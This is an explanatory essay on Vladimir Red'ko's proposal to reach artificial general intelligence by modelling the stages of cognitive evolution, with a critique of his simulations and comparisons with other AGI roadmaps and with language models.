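# Vladimir Red'ko's proposal to reach artificial general intelligence by modelling the evolution of thinking

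## The argument for starting from evolution

Vladimir Red'ko is a Russian physicist and cyberneticist who has argued since the early 2000s that artificial intelligence (AI) lacks a scientific foundation, and that the study of cognitive evolution could supply one. Cognitive evolution is his term for the evolution of animals' abilities to know their world, ending in human thinking. He proposes to build mathematical and computer models of its main stages, from the reflexes of simple organisms up to logic, for AI researchers to work from. His main statement of the idea is the chapter *The Natural Way to Artificial Intelligence* (2007), in the volume *Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can solve problems across many domains, as people can. Red'ko's phrase for the goal is "human level intelligence".

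According to Principia Cybernetica's *About Vladimir Red'ko* (1998), Red'ko took a doctorate at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 1978 and worked in industrial research institutes on the theory behind magnetic microelectronic devices. From 1979 his interest shifted to why and how highly organised biological information systems arose, and he later joined the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics. By 2006, when he published *Каков естественный путь к искусственному интеллекту?* ("What is the natural way to artificial intelligence?"), he was deputy director for science at the Institute of Optical and Neural Technologies of the Russian Academy of Sciences. His field is evolutionary cybernetics, the study of how control and information processing evolved in living things. His main books are *Evolutionary Cybernetics* (2001), *Evolution, Neural Networks, Intelligence* (2005),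 which reached a seventh edition in 2011, and a collection he edited, *From Models of Behaviour to Artificial Intelligence* (2006). dblp's bibliography, *Vladimir G. Red'ko*, lists papers on cognitive evolution up to 2019 and one on modelling insight in 2023.

Most of the modelling that Red'ko builds on comes from a field called adaptive behaviour. The term means behaviour that changes to keep an organism alive in a changing environment, and since about 1990 it has also been the name of the research community that models it. These researchers build agents, or "animats" (from "animal" and "robot"), which are simulated animals or real robots whose rules of behaviour imitate those of animals. The field's minimum programme, as Red'ko describes it, is to find designs that let an animal or robot get by in a variable environment. He wants to pursue its maximum programme, which is to trace the evolution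 of animal cognition all the way to human intelligence.

### A science for an applied field

Red'ko regards AI as an applied field and argues that applied fields do well when they can draw on a strong science. His example in the 2007 chapter is microelectronics, which grew in the second half of the twentieth century out of solid state physics, the study of how matter behaves in crystals and other solids. Physicists studied solids out of interest, largely regardless of applications, and engineers could then use their theories. Red'ko proposes that the study of cognitive evolution could do the same for AI. For the parallel to hold, that study has to be useful to engineers and interesting enough that scientists would pursue it even without applications.

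This is too strong as a rule about technology, and the steam engine is the usual counterexample. The University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat* describes thermodynamics, the science of heat, as largely a product of the steam engine, and dates its firm establishment to after 1850. Steam had been driving factories for decades by then. Lienhard (2006), in *Exploring the Science and History of Thermodynamics*, describes an engine James Watt built in 1788, which drove 43 metal-polishing machines in a Birmingham works for 70 years, nearly all of them before the theory had settled.

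Red'ko could appeal to a qualification that Crawford (2018) makes. Engineers needed thermodynamics to optimise the steam engine but not to invent it, though its inventors did need some understanding of atmospheric pressure, which experimenters had demonstrated in the 1600s. Some science came first, but much more came after the engines were running. If AI follows that pattern, a theory of intelligence may be valuable but arrive only after working systems exist. Language models trained on text succeeded without a theory of cognitive evolution, which looks more like the history of the steam engine than that of the transistor.

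The analogy also leaves out a difference between the two sciences. Solid state physics describes how the material of a transistor works, not how crystals formed. A historian of intelligence might know when the conditioned reflex appeared and why it was useful without knowing how to build one. Red'ko's method partly answers this objection, because he wants working models of what evolution achieved at each stage. In his 2002 essay *Пролегомены к теории происхождения мышления* ("Prolegomena to a theory of the origin of thinking"; Red'ko 2004), he says that modellers probably need not reproduce mutation and selection at all. He thinks it would be more sensible to build separate models of the "intelligent" behaviour of, say, a bacterium, a mollusc and a dog, and thread them like pieces of meat on a single "evolutionary skewer".

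This plan is more practical than the word "evolution" suggests. It also weakens the case for starting from evolution, since the scientific value would come from the models and evolutionary history would only put them in order. A neuroscientist or a researcher in animal learning could offer AI much the same models without that ordering.

In *Моделирование когнитивной эволюции* ("Modelling cognitive evolution"), Red'ko (2010) explains why he would not start from neurons. He compares the choice to one in physics, where thermodynamics describes heat in bulk and statistical physics describes the same phenomena molecule by molecule. Both are legitimate, but for behaviour he expects the bulk description to produce results sooner, because it is very hard to build a picture of a whole animal from the workings of its neurons, synapses and molecules.

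### Why logic applies to nature

Red'ko thinks the subject is worth pursuing for its own sake because of an old problem in the theory of knowledge. Physics owes its power to mathematics, but mathematicians prove theorems by thinking alone, so it is unclear why their results should hold for real things. In the 2010 paper he asks more generally why the logic of human thinking applies to the knowledge of nature.

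Red'ko begins with Immanuel Kant's answer from the 1780s. Kant took adult human thinking as fixed and examined how it works without asking where it came from. He concluded that people bring to experience a system of categories and rules of inference, including cause and effect, that is a priori, meaning they have it before any experience. Kant accepted the odd-sounding consequence that human understanding prescribes laws to nature rather than drawing them from it. Red'ko finds this logical enough given Kant's starting point, and reasonable for someone writing before Darwin.

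The evolutionary revision came from Konrad Lorenz, a Nobel laureate and a founder of ethology, the science of animal behaviour. In *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), Lorenz agreed with Kant that the categories come before the individual's experience, but he attributed them to the central nervous system, an organ shaped by a very long history of coping with the real world. The categories fit that world for the same reason that a horse's hoof suits the steppe before the foal is born and a fish's fin suits water before the fish hatches. Nobody supposes that the fin determines the water's properties. Red'ko concludes from this that "pure reason" has empirical roots in the history of the species, and that no one can answer the question without considering evolution.

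Red'ko was cautious about this argument at first, writing in the earlier essay that Lorenz's criticism of Kant only hints at a way to solve the problem and is far from solving it. Lorenz's paper contains a good reason for caution. Lorenz compares the categories to the coarse dots of a newspaper photograph, which look fine at a distance but not under a magnifying glass. He says that the ordinary intuition of space and the category of causality both fail in nuclear physics and wave mechanics. Yet mathematics works extremely well in those fields. Natural selection can plausibly explain why rough causal reasoning succeeds with stones, weather and prey, but it has no obvious bearing on why equations hold inside the atom. Modern science is also only about four centuries old, too short a time for selection to have fitted human brains to it. Since Red'ko was asking about physics, the evolutionary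 argument answers only the easy part of his question.

Red'ko's argument also has a problem of circularity. He wrote in 2004 that one must either doubt all the scientific knowledge that human thinking has produced or try to justify that thinking. Models of evolution cannot justify it, because both the models and the theory of evolution are products of the same thinking. If we assume that science is broadly right, the models could still explain how creatures capable of science came about. That more modest result would be enough for his argument about AI, which needs only that scientists have their own reasons to study cognitive evolution. The origin of human reasoning is an attractive topic, but Red'ko complains that philosophers give it too little attention. He cites Karl Popper, who held that the human ability to know results from natural selection, and says that philosophers in this tradition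 treat the point as almost trivial and go on to discuss how scientific theories compete.

### The mathematician and the dog

If logic evolved, something like it ought to turn up in animals. Red'ko's candidate is the conditioned reflex, a learned response to a signal that has regularly preceded something important, such as food. In Ivan Pavlov's experiments a dog hears a sound and then gets food, which makes it salivate. After enough repetitions the sound alone makes it salivate. Red'ko describes this as a small inference. He sets it beside modus ponens, the elementary rule of deduction which says that if A holds, and B follows from A, then B holds. In his notation, with CS for the conditioned stimulus (the sound) and US for the unconditioned stimulus (the food):

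- Mathematician: {A, A → B} ⇒ B
- Dog: {CS, CS → US} ⇒ US

The dog remembers that food follows the sound, so when the sound occurs, it expects food. Red'ko then conjectures, in tentative terms, that the dog's memory holds a whole network of such links, in which notions like "food" and "danger" are tied to the animal's needs, "food" is also tied to "meat", and each bout of conditioning adds a connection. He notes that AI researchers use similar semantic networks.

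He adds a parallel with David Hume, who asked in 1748 what justifies saying that one event causes another. People who have often seen a moving billiard ball hit a resting one, and the resting ball move off, call the hit the cause. Hume could find no better ground for this than habit and a certain inner feeling. Red'ko suggests that a similar feeling makes the dog connect the sound with the food, and that one could look for the neural network that produces it, in a dog or some simpler animal. Hume's philosophical question would then become an experimental one. This comparison is stronger than the one with modus ponens because both the dog and the person watching billiards use induction, going from repeated experience to an expectation.

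Red'ko grants that the mathematician is doing something different from the dog, and in 2010 he explains the difference. The mathematician's B follows formally from A, whereas the dog links two events in time and builds up that link through observation. If the food stops coming, the dog's response fades, but no number of failed expectations counts against modus ponens.

Any device that stores a rule and applies it to the case at hand, such as a thermostat, also shares this form. The dog is impressive because it learns the rule from experience. Modus ponens has no counterpart to that learning, since it takes "B follows from A" as given. The diagram therefore compares the mathematician only with the dog's application of the rule, which is the less interesting part of what the dog does.

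Red'ko tries to bridge the gap by suggesting that the simplest deductive rules may have arisen as generalisations of inductive ones. This is possible, but a likeness between two abilities does not show that one descends from the other. In Lorenz's favourite example, fishes, birds, mammals, crayfish and several other groups evolved their fins independently because they all had to deal with water. Conditioning and deduction could likewise be separate adaptations to a world in which some things regularly follow others. Or deductive logic could be mostly a cultural invention that people learn through language and teaching.

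To decide between these, someone would have to show the intermediate stages by which an animal that expects food after a sound could give rise to one that accepts a conclusion about things it has never met. Red'ko mentions work that might lead there. Vityaev and Demin had begun to study an "inductive logic" for agents, and he says that one could try to extend it to the passage from induction to deduction, though as of 2010 this extension was only a suggestion for research.

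### From bacteria to logic

Red'ko places a series of what he calls "intelligent inventions" of biological evolution between the simplest organisms and the mathematician. The 2007 chapter begins with bacteria. *Escherichia coli* feeds mainly on glucose. When glucose is missing and another sugar, lactose, is present, the bacterium starts making enzymes that convert lactose into glucose, and it stops when glucose returns. Each bacterium inherits this rule in its genome. Red'ko regards the response as an unconditioned reflex at the molecular level.

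Next comes habituation, the fading of a response to something that turns out not to matter. For example, an infusorium, a single-celled water creature, twitches when a drop of water hits it and twitches less with each further drop. In experiments that W. Kinastowski published in 1963, the effect took 10 to 30 minutes to form and lasted one to three hours. The individual now briefly stores something it did not inherit.

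With a conditioned reflex, an individual animal stores a relation between two events. The memory lasts several weeks in lower vertebrates and can last years in higher animals. According to Red'ko, an animal midway through training also responds to stimuli that resemble the signal, and only later narrows its response to the right one. A reflex that has died out can return by itself some hours later. He notes that existing mathematical models did not yet capture this spontaneous recovery or the role of motivation in learning.

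Red'ko describes the levels above this one in less detail. They include instrumental conditioning, in which an animal has to discover for itself which action brings the reward, and chains of reflexes, which build new responses on old ones. Then come the apes that Wolfgang Köhler studied, which used sticks and boxes to reach food and so, Red'ko argues, must have used some model of their surroundings. Human logic is at the top. He says that he mentions only some of the levels between the conditioned reflex and human intelligence, that the existing models are fragmentary, and that none of them describes a transition from one level to the next. Three years later, in the 2010 paper, he still sees a few small fragments of the picture and no clear sequence of models.

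Red'ko chose the order of the series himself, and none of the living species in it is the ancestor of another. Lorenz might have objected to this order. According to *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, he at first held that flexible or intelligent behaviour does not evolve from instinctive behaviour, a view that contradicted virtually everyone else's assumptions at the time. His view is therefore weak evidence against Red'ko, but it does show that one can accept an evolutionary origin for the categories without accepting a progression from reflex to reason.

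For a general account of how one level gives rise to the next, Red'ko turns to Valentin Turchin, whose book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) introduced the metasystem transition. This is the step at which several systems come under a new controlling system and form a higher level. In symbols, S′ = C + ΣSᵢ, where the Sᵢ are the lower systems, C is the new controller and S′ is the result, which can itself become a component in the next transition. Turchin's list for the history of life, as Red'ko gives it, is:

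- control of position: movement
- control of movement: irritability, or simple reflex
- control of irritability: complex reflex
- control of reflex: associating, or conditioned reflex
- control of associating: human thinking
- control of human thinking: culture

The bottom of the list is the most concrete. In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin describes how organs such as cilia and flagella connected parts of the cell and set them in motion. At first, this motion was unrelated to the surroundings. Irritability arose when the state of the environment began to determine how the cell moved. The organs of motion are the lower systems in this example, and the controller makes their movement depend on the environment. Turchin compares these transitions to phase transitions in physics. He expects the lower systems to improve gradually before a transition and to multiply once they have a controller.

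The scheme is attractive to someone who wants to build minds because, unlike a list of inventions, it suggests a procedure, which is to get one level working and then add a controller over several copies of it. Red'ko later arranges his own proposal as five steps of modelling and describes the last, from a dog's intelligence to a human's, as a metasystem transition.

But the formula does not specify the controller. "Control of associating" names whatever makes human thought different from a dog's associations, and an engineer would still have to find out what that is. Turchin goes from the conditioned reflex to human thinking in a single step, while Red'ko's series puts instrumental learning, chains of reflexes and tool-using apes in between. Turchin's theory therefore gives little help with the stages that matter most for AGI. He acknowledged that so little was known about thinking and the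 brain that any theory of the whole phenomenon, including his own, was hypothetical.

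## The stages and the simulations behind them

Red'ko's 2007 chapter ends with five steps from instinct to human thinking. He had working simulations for the first two and describes the other three in prose. In these simulations, an agent has a single resource, R, a number representing its energy or vital reserve. Successful actions raise R, unsuccessful ones lower it, and the agent dies when R runs out.

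### Step 1: evolved instincts

In the first step, agents evolve but do not learn during their lives. Each agent's genome fixes how it responds to its surroundings. Agents with plenty of resource reproduce, and their offspring inherit the genome with small random changes.

Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev describe the supporting model in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* (2001). They placed 200 agents on a line of 900 cells, where patches of grass appear at random and last for 20 time steps. An agent sees only its own cell and the two beside it. At each step it rests, moves, jumps, eats or mates.

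A neural network controls the agent. It has seven neurons, one for each action (counting left and right separately), and each neuron receives the same nine inputs. Three inputs register grass in the three visible cells, two register neighbours on either side, two register how ready those neighbours are to mate, and two carry the agent's own motivations. The agent performs the action whose neuron has the largest output. The 9 × 7 = 63 connection weights make up the genome. A newborn inherits each weight at random from one parent or the other, with a small mutation added.

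A motivation is a number that says how strongly an unmet need presses on the agent. There is one for food and one for reproduction:

- M_E = max((R₀ − R)/R₀, 0)
- M_R = min(R/R₁, 1)

R₀ is a comfortable level of resource and R₁ is the level best suited to reproduction, which the researchers set at half of R₀. If R₀ is 10,000 and R₁ is 5,000, a hungry agent with R = 1,000 has M_E = 0.9 and M_R = 0.2, while a well-fed agent with R = 8,000 has M_E = 0.2 and M_R = 1.

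These numbers affect behaviour only through their weights, which started at zero. However, the researchers gave the first agents some instincts: to eat grass or move towards it, to try to mate with any neighbour, and to jump away when there were neighbours on both sides. They then compared populations with and without working motivation inputs.

| Chance per step that grass appears in a cell | Without motivations | With motivations |
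|---|---|---|
| 1/2000 | die out | die out |
| 1/200 | die out | survive |
| 1/20 | survive | survive in larger numbers |

The top row follows from arithmetic. If an agent uses 1 unit by resting for one step, a patch of grass provides 200. At 1/2000 the whole line grows about 90 units of food per step, less than half of what 200 resting agents use. The middle row is more informative. An attempt to mate uses 20 units even if it fails, and a child receives 1,000 from its parents. Agents without motivations tried to mate whenever they saw a neighbour, while those with motivations evolved to do so when well fed and to look for food when hungry. Although nobody had programmed the rule, both kinds also evolved to rest when they saw nothing nearby.

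Burtsev and colleagues interpret this as a new level of control over the old reflexes, like one of Turchin's metasystem transitions. That overstates the result, because they wrote the motivation formulas themselves and only the agents' use of the signals evolved. The comparison is also unfair. Agents without motivations have no information about their own energy, so the experiment mainly shows that this information is useful. A fairer control group would have received the plain value of R. The published population curves are examples, with no count of how many runs gave similar results.

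### Step 2: learning within a lifetime

In the second step, agents also learn. If an action raises an agent's resource, the agent's network changes to make that action more likely in the same situation. If the resource falls, the action becomes less likely.

Red'ko takes his learning rule from David Ackley and Michael Littman. It adapts back-propagation, the standard method of training a neural network, which adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to a known target. An agent on its own has no such target, so the rule derives one from the reward or punishment that follows an action. Suppose three actions have outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4, and the agent takes the first. After a reward the target is (1, 0, 0), and after a punishment it is (0, 1, 1). A punishment therefore encourages all the other actions equally, which works well with two actions but gives the agent very little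 guidance with twenty.

Red'ko used the rule in a model of "Web agents" that he developed with Ben Goertzel and Yuri Macklakov. The agents live in separate populations spread over the internet, travel between them, exchange information, and earn energy by solving tasks. Each agent has two networks. One selects its actions and changes only through evolution, while the other solves the tasks and learns. Red'ko imagined companies using such agents, with human supervisors rewarding them. The 2007 chapter reports only preliminary runs, without figures, in which the agents found "simple forms of adaptive behavior".

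A 2010 model provides better evidence. In it, simulated "lizards" choose at every step between a stone and a burrow. The temperature on the stone rises and falls in a cycle of 20 steps, while the burrow stays close to a reference temperature, T₀. The reward is proportional to T − T₀, so the lizard does best by being as hot as possible, even though *Models of Cognitive Evolution*, which gives the full equations, describes T₀ as the lizard's optimum temperature. The lizard should therefore sit on the stone in the warm half of the cycle and hide in the burrow in the cold half.

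Each lizard has one network that predicts the next temperature from the last ten and another, the critic, that estimates how much future reward each place will bring. The lizard takes the place with the higher estimate 95% of the time. It learns from the error in its estimates:

δ(t) = r(t+1) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r is the reward, V is the critic's estimate, and γ = 0.9 makes later rewards count for less. If the outcome is better than the critic's estimate, δ is positive and the estimate goes up.

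Evolution acts on the weights a lizard has at birth. The lizard adjusts a working copy during its life but passes on only the original weights, with mutations. After 1,000 steps, the best of ten lizards becomes the parent of the whole next generation. Averaged over 1,000 runs, learning and evolution together increased the best lizard's resource more effectively than either did alone.

Individual runs often showed the Baldwin effect as well, named after James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. Organisms first evolve the ability to learn something useful. Because learning takes time and energy, selection then favours mutants that can do it from birth. In one run, the best lizards of the first two generations began to gain resource only after 200 to 500 steps. By the fifth generation, the best lizard did well from the start, and learning added little. Red'ko writes that learned skills can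 become inborn in only three to five generations, even though no lizard inherits what its parent learned.

That is very fast, but the model makes it easy. There are only two actions, a single winner produces all the offspring, and the same temperature cycle returns in every generation, so a fixed policy can be as good as a learned one. Each gene is also just the starting value of one connection. Red'ko's later work suggests that this last simplification matters. *Multilevel cognitive processes*, a set of slides by Red'ko and Sokhova from 2022, summarises models in which the genotype and the learned phenotype are simple strings of symbols. Skills became inborn in those models too, but not when Red'ko replaced the strings with networks of randomly connected logic elements. There he found only a "hiding effect", in which strong learning slows down evolution. He and Sokhova attribute the difference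 to a weaker correlation between genotype and phenotype. Animal genomes do not list the strength of every synapse, so the quick result with the lizards may not carry over to real animals.

### Step 3: several competing needs

In step 3 an agent has several needs, such as energy, security, reproduction and knowledge. Each need has its own resource and a motivation that falls as that resource grows. The strongest motivation governs behaviour, and the agent learns only from changes in the matching resource. An agent that drops its food while escaping from a predator would still strengthen the escape behaviour, because its security has improved. Red'ko treats curiosity as the motivation that goes with knowledge.

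His group has since modelled parts of this. One model in *Models of Cognitive Evolution* has a world of two cells, one safe and one dangerous, which swap roles every 100 steps. Learning agents settled into stable behaviour after about 5,000 steps, while evolution without learning took about 100,000. Just after a swap, the share of learning agents moving to the other cell rose from 5% to 60%. But the agents had only one resource and no separate motivations, so their needs did not compete.

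The 2022 model by Red'ko and Sokhova comes closer. Predators wander at random over a grid of 900 cells, and the agents have motivations to eat, reproduce, stay safe and explore. Each agent's strongest motivation determines its action. When the leading motivation was picked at random instead, the population survived with food in 800 cells but died out with food in 400. Safety became the important motivation when food was plentiful, and reproduction did when it was scarce. The genome consists of only four numbers, which set the strengths of the motivations, and the agents learn nothing during their lives. Neither model, then, tests the learning rule that Red'ko proposed for this step.

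### Step 4: prediction and "dog-level" intelligence

Red'ko considers step 4 the most interesting and important for both science and AI, though he also calls it "quite imaginary". It draws on the theory of functional systems, which the Russian neurophysiologist Pyotr Anokhin developed from the 1930s to the 1970s as an alternative to the theory of reflexes. A reflex ends in an action, whereas a functional system ends in a result. Red'ko, Prokhorov and Burtsev, in *Theory of Functional Systems, Adaptive Critics and Neural Networks* (2004), describe how it works:

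1. The brain combines the most pressing need with information from the surroundings and from memory.
2. It selects an action.
3. It forms a prediction of the result, which Anokhin called the "acceptor of the action result".
4. The animal acts and perceives what has happened.
5. The brain compares the result with the prediction and begins again if they differ.

For example, a dog might push at a door with its nose. If the door opens, as the dog predicted, the cycle ends. If the door sticks, the dog tries something else.

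Red'ko imagines an agent whose hunger revives its memories of meat and of the situations in which it found meat. The agent predicts what each possible action would lead to, picks one, and strengthens the relevant connections if the prediction comes true. Groups of neurons that fire together store general notions, and the links between these groups form a semantic network from which the agent can draw conclusions. Red'ko calls this "dog-level" intelligence. But he passes quickly over prediction, which is the hardest part. He admits that it is "rather non-trivial" and then writes, "imagine that our animat is able to make a prognosis".

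The Animat Brain project was meant to fill this gap. The 2004 design by Red'ko and colleagues arranges many functional systems in a hierarchy, with survival at the top, the main needs below it and smaller goals further down. Each system has a network that predicts the next situation and a critic that rates it. Only one system is active at a time. It can act itself or hand control to a lower system and wait for a report, and the safety system can interrupt a search for food. Small prediction errors lead to fine adjustments, while a large one sets off a broader search, with more random actions and possibly new functional systems.

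That paper contains no simulations. A later paper by Red'ko and six co-authors, *Project animat brain* (2007), adds a single model of predictive behaviour in a grid world with landmarks. In another 2007 article, Red'ko advised caution, writing that the need to make all the parts work together seriously constrains the design.

A forerunner of the lizard model gave Red'ko another reason for caution. It simulated stockbrokers that had the same pair of networks and kept all their capital in either shares or cash. The predicted price changes were about 25 times too large in some runs and had the wrong sign in others, but the brokers still traded almost optimally. He concluded that practice is not the criterion of truth. The trading worked because the predictions had roughly the right shape, and evolution only had to connect them to the right choice between two actions.

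This finding also affects his philosophical argument, in which natural selection made human thinking fit the world. The brokers survived selection with a model of the market that was right in shape but wrong in size or direction. Selection rewards any model that leads to good actions, and in a simple world that model may be fairly inaccurate.

It also shows why we can learn so little about the later steps from small simulations. They are good for testing whether a mechanism works, and they can produce results their makers didn't expect, as happened with the brokers. But if simple rules are enough to thrive in a world, as they are in a line of cells with grass, selection will not favour agents that reason or talk. To see reasoning evolve, a modeller needs a world in which agents without it fail.

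### Step 5: language and thinking about thinking

The last step begins with a society of "dog-level" agents that can communicate. Communication helps them act together and grows into a language whose words make their notions more stable. They invent numerals to plan joint actions. Red'ko suggests that at this point they think roughly as an ancient tribe of hunters did. Then some of them, like the mathematicians and philosophers of ancient Greece, set out to create the strongest possible form of thinking and a special language for discussing it. He calls this step "quite fantastic" but thinks one could try to model it.

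The experiment in Red'ko's 2010 survey that comes closest to step 5 is by Marocco and Nolfi. They evolved the neural networks of four robots that had to divide themselves evenly between two feeding places. Over 2,000 generations, the robots developed five signals of different loudness and used them to solve the task fairly reliably. The signals helped the robots act together, as communication does at the start of step 5, but they are very far from a language with numerals.

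Greek philosophers did not have more highly evolved brains than hunters, so this last transition was cultural. A model of it would need to include teaching, records and argument across generations, and the methods of steps 1 to 4 provide none of these. It would also have to explain why anyone wanted a stronger form of thinking. The need for knowledge in step 3 might be the motive, but Red'ko does not connect the two.

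### The later programme and its progress

Red'ko set out the programme differently in 2006, as five points labelled A to E, and repeated them in 2010. The chapter with the five steps appeared between these two papers but is probably older than both, since its newest references date from 2001. The A-to-E version merges the first three steps and divides the fourth into three parts.

| Programme of 2006 and 2010 | Steps of 2007 | Related work by 2010 |
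|---|---|---|
| A. Agents with several needs | 1–3 | The world with a safe and a dangerous cell |
| B. General concepts | 4 | A food-finding agent |
| C. Causal links in memory | 4 | Models of conditioned reflexes |
| D. Logical inference in animals | 4 | Vityaev and Demin's "inductive logic" |
| E. Communication and language | 5 | Marocco and Nolfi's robots |

This version is better because it divides the step that most needed dividing. Its ending is also more modest, since point E covers how language contributed to human logic and leaves out the society of philosophers. In 2006, point A was to build on the Animat Brain project, but by 2010 Red'ko had dropped that project from the programme and called only for models of simple organisms with several needs.

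Point B is about concepts such as "master", "stranger" and "food", which Red'ko thinks a dog has without having words for them. He expects evolution to favour concepts because they save memory and processing time. His evidence is an agent that learns to find food on a grid. It sees whether there is food in each of four cells, giving 16 possible situations, and has five actions, giving 80 possible rules. After learning, it mainly used 16 of these rules. *Models of Cognitive Evolution* describes them as a few general heuristics, such as eating food in the agent's own cell and turning towards food at the side. But the agent seems to have learned one rule for each situation, and the researchers, rather than the agent, noticed the pattern. An agent without concepts also needs twice as many rules for each additional yes-or-no input. With 20 inputs instead of four, it would face more than a million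 situations.

Other groups did most of the work on points C and D. The most elaborate example in the 2010 survey is NOMAD, a wheeled robot from Gerald Edelman's Neurosciences Institute with a simulated brain of 90,000 neurons. It learned to find a hidden platform in a room within 10 to 20 attempts, and regions of its model hippocampus formed links that reflected cause and effect. For inference, Vityaev and Demin showed that a logic-based control system could find food better than reinforcement learning. Red'ko concluded that researchers had done some work on every point, but that they were gathering material more than studying cognitive evolution in sequence.

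He has not claimed much more since. In *On the way to the modeling of thinking* (2017), Red'ko and Sokhova still called the programme "preliminary" and its models "initial". The later papers listed in dblp move towards step 4. They cover how New Caledonian crows form plans (2015 and 2016), an agent that builds its own simple knowledge base (2022) and insight (2023). But in the 2022 slides, Red'ko and Sokhova end their account of the agents with four needs by listing agents with internal models of the world as future research. None of the titles in the dblp list mentions language.

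## Comparison with other routes to general intelligence

Other researchers were pursuing the same goal from different starting points, several of them in the same 2007 volume as Red'ko. In their introduction to the volume, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the editors Pennachin and Goertzel divide AI research into eight kinds: symbolic systems, symbolic systems that handle uncertainty, neural networks, evolutionary programming, artificial life, program search, embedded systems and combinations of these. Doug Lenat's symbolic project Cyc, begun in the mid-1980s, started from common-sense facts, which its staff typed into a database in formal logic. Program search starts from a mathematical theory of ideal intelligence that is impractical to run, and researchers look for workable approximations to it. The editors left a few chapters unclassified, including Eliezer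 Yudkowsky's, which starts from a new theory of human intelligence.

Red'ko's simulations belong to artificial life, which the editors said had remained "basically a dream and a vision". Simulated organisms had evolved and interacted in interesting ways, they wrote, but nobody had come close to creating one with general intelligence. Steve Grand had made limited progress with the game *Creatures*. Tom Ray's Network Tierra project, which had similar ambitions, seemed to have stalled at simple multicellular forms. Red'ko's own models have not changed this, since they still get no further than parts of the third step.

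The editors wrote that none of the other routes had yet been proven either, and that AGI might come from methods unrelated to any in the book. They favoured combining approaches, as they were trying to do in their own system, Novamente, but warned that researchers' hunches about their own projects are "highly chancy". Today's strongest systems are neural networks, a category that the editors thought had produced relatively few direct attempts at AGI. Their examples, such as Stephen Grossberg's models of particular brain regions, are not much like language models.

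### Animal stages by engineering

Peter Voss's design, described in the same volume, follows an order similar to Red'ko's. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), an earlier online version of the chapter, describes a scale of adaptability from responses fixed in the genes, through the flexible learning of an animal such as a dog, to human learning. Voss planned to build animal-level cognition first and add abstract thought, language and formal logic later. Red'ko took this order from the history of life, whereas Voss, as an engineer, reasoned that perception, action and abstract thought all consist of processing patterns, so a general system for handling patterns should come first.

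Voss rejected evolution as a way of building the system, calling it "extremely inefficient" both in nature and in computers. He argued that it needs more trials than everyday problem solving allows and that its solutions are usually hard to understand. The last objection is a problem for Red'ko, who wants to give engineers a science they can use. If simulated evolution produced a network that nobody understood, scientists would still have to explain how it worked. But Red'ko had said that modellers need not reproduce mutation and selection. If they build each stage by hand, as he suggested, his proposal is very close to Voss's, and evolutionary history is useful only if it is a better guide than an engineer's judgement to what should come first.

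Voss measured progress by how well a system acquired new skills, and one of the main tests was whether it could form concepts by itself. The results have been modest. Voss writes in *The Secret is Out* that a prototype gave several impressive demonstrations around 2019, after which the company turned to products for call centres. To make these reliable quickly, it added many hand-written rules for language, logic and business, because customers wanted higher-level abilities that the animal-level system had not developed. Voss has since started a new project aimed at adult human intelligence. Voss and Jovanović (2023) argued in *Concepts is All You Need* that ChatGPT and other statistical systems had no clear path to AGI.

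### Milestones from childhood

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) bases its roadmap on child development. The roadmap, by twelve researchers including Goertzel, appeared in *AI Magazine* and grew out of a 2009 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee. It has two axes. One follows Jean Piaget's four stages of individual development: an infant's perception and movement, a small child's mental images and language, an older child's elementary logic, and an adolescent's deduction and reasoning about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from people around them. Speech turns into silent thought, teachers help a child do slightly more than it could alone, and each culture hands down tools such as books and calculators. The second axis includes the teaching and written records that Red'ko's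 step 5 lacks.

On this map the group placed seven scenarios. In one, a system must learn unfamiliar video games from the picture, the sound and the score. In another, a robot enters a stranger's house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee. In a virtual preschool, Ben might move a ball to another box while Sam is out of the room, and the agent has to say where Sam will think it is. Together, the tasks should cover 14 areas of human competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction. Adams and colleagues suggested that a system that did well in half of these areas, in several scenarios, would represent very substantial progress, and one that managed 90% would have almost reached the goal, though they admitted that this was not a precise measure. Because someone could pass a long list of tasks by bundling together a specialised program for each, they recommended broad tasks in settings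 the builders had not seen beforehand.

The group deliberately set no order for the abilities. Logic researchers tend to begin with language and inference, and robotics researchers with perception and movement, so a fixed order would have favoured one side. To the argument that AGI must follow the human path in a similar body, Adams and colleagues replied that nobody yet knew how to build such a system, and that groups should meanwhile work on different parts of the map at once. Someone studying classroom learning could have a person stand in for the vision system, whereas under Red'ko's plan that researcher would have to wait until the lower stages had been modelled.

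Red'ko gives no dates, benchmarks or criteria for success for his steps, so it is hard to tell whether his 2022 agents with four needs have completed step 3, or what would make an agent "dog-level". He had material for such tests. A model of the conditioned reflex would have to reproduce spontaneous recovery, for example, and Köhler's experiments with apes could supply a test for planning. Red'ko might answer that basic science does not follow a schedule, and that the physicists in his microelectronics analogy had no milestones leading to the transistor. But those physicists could check their theories against measurements of real solids, whereas he rarely makes a comparable check of his simulations against real animals.

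### Learning from human text

The route that has produced today's strongest systems begins close to where Red'ko's ends, with human language. Engineers train a large neural network to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous body of human writing, adjusting the network's weights to make the correct continuation more likely. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. This second stage resembles the learning in Red'ko's step 2, except that the model has already learned language.

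By late 2026 such systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains a proof from November. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the ordinary method takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the limit to be 2. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the limit is exactly 9/4, or 2.25.

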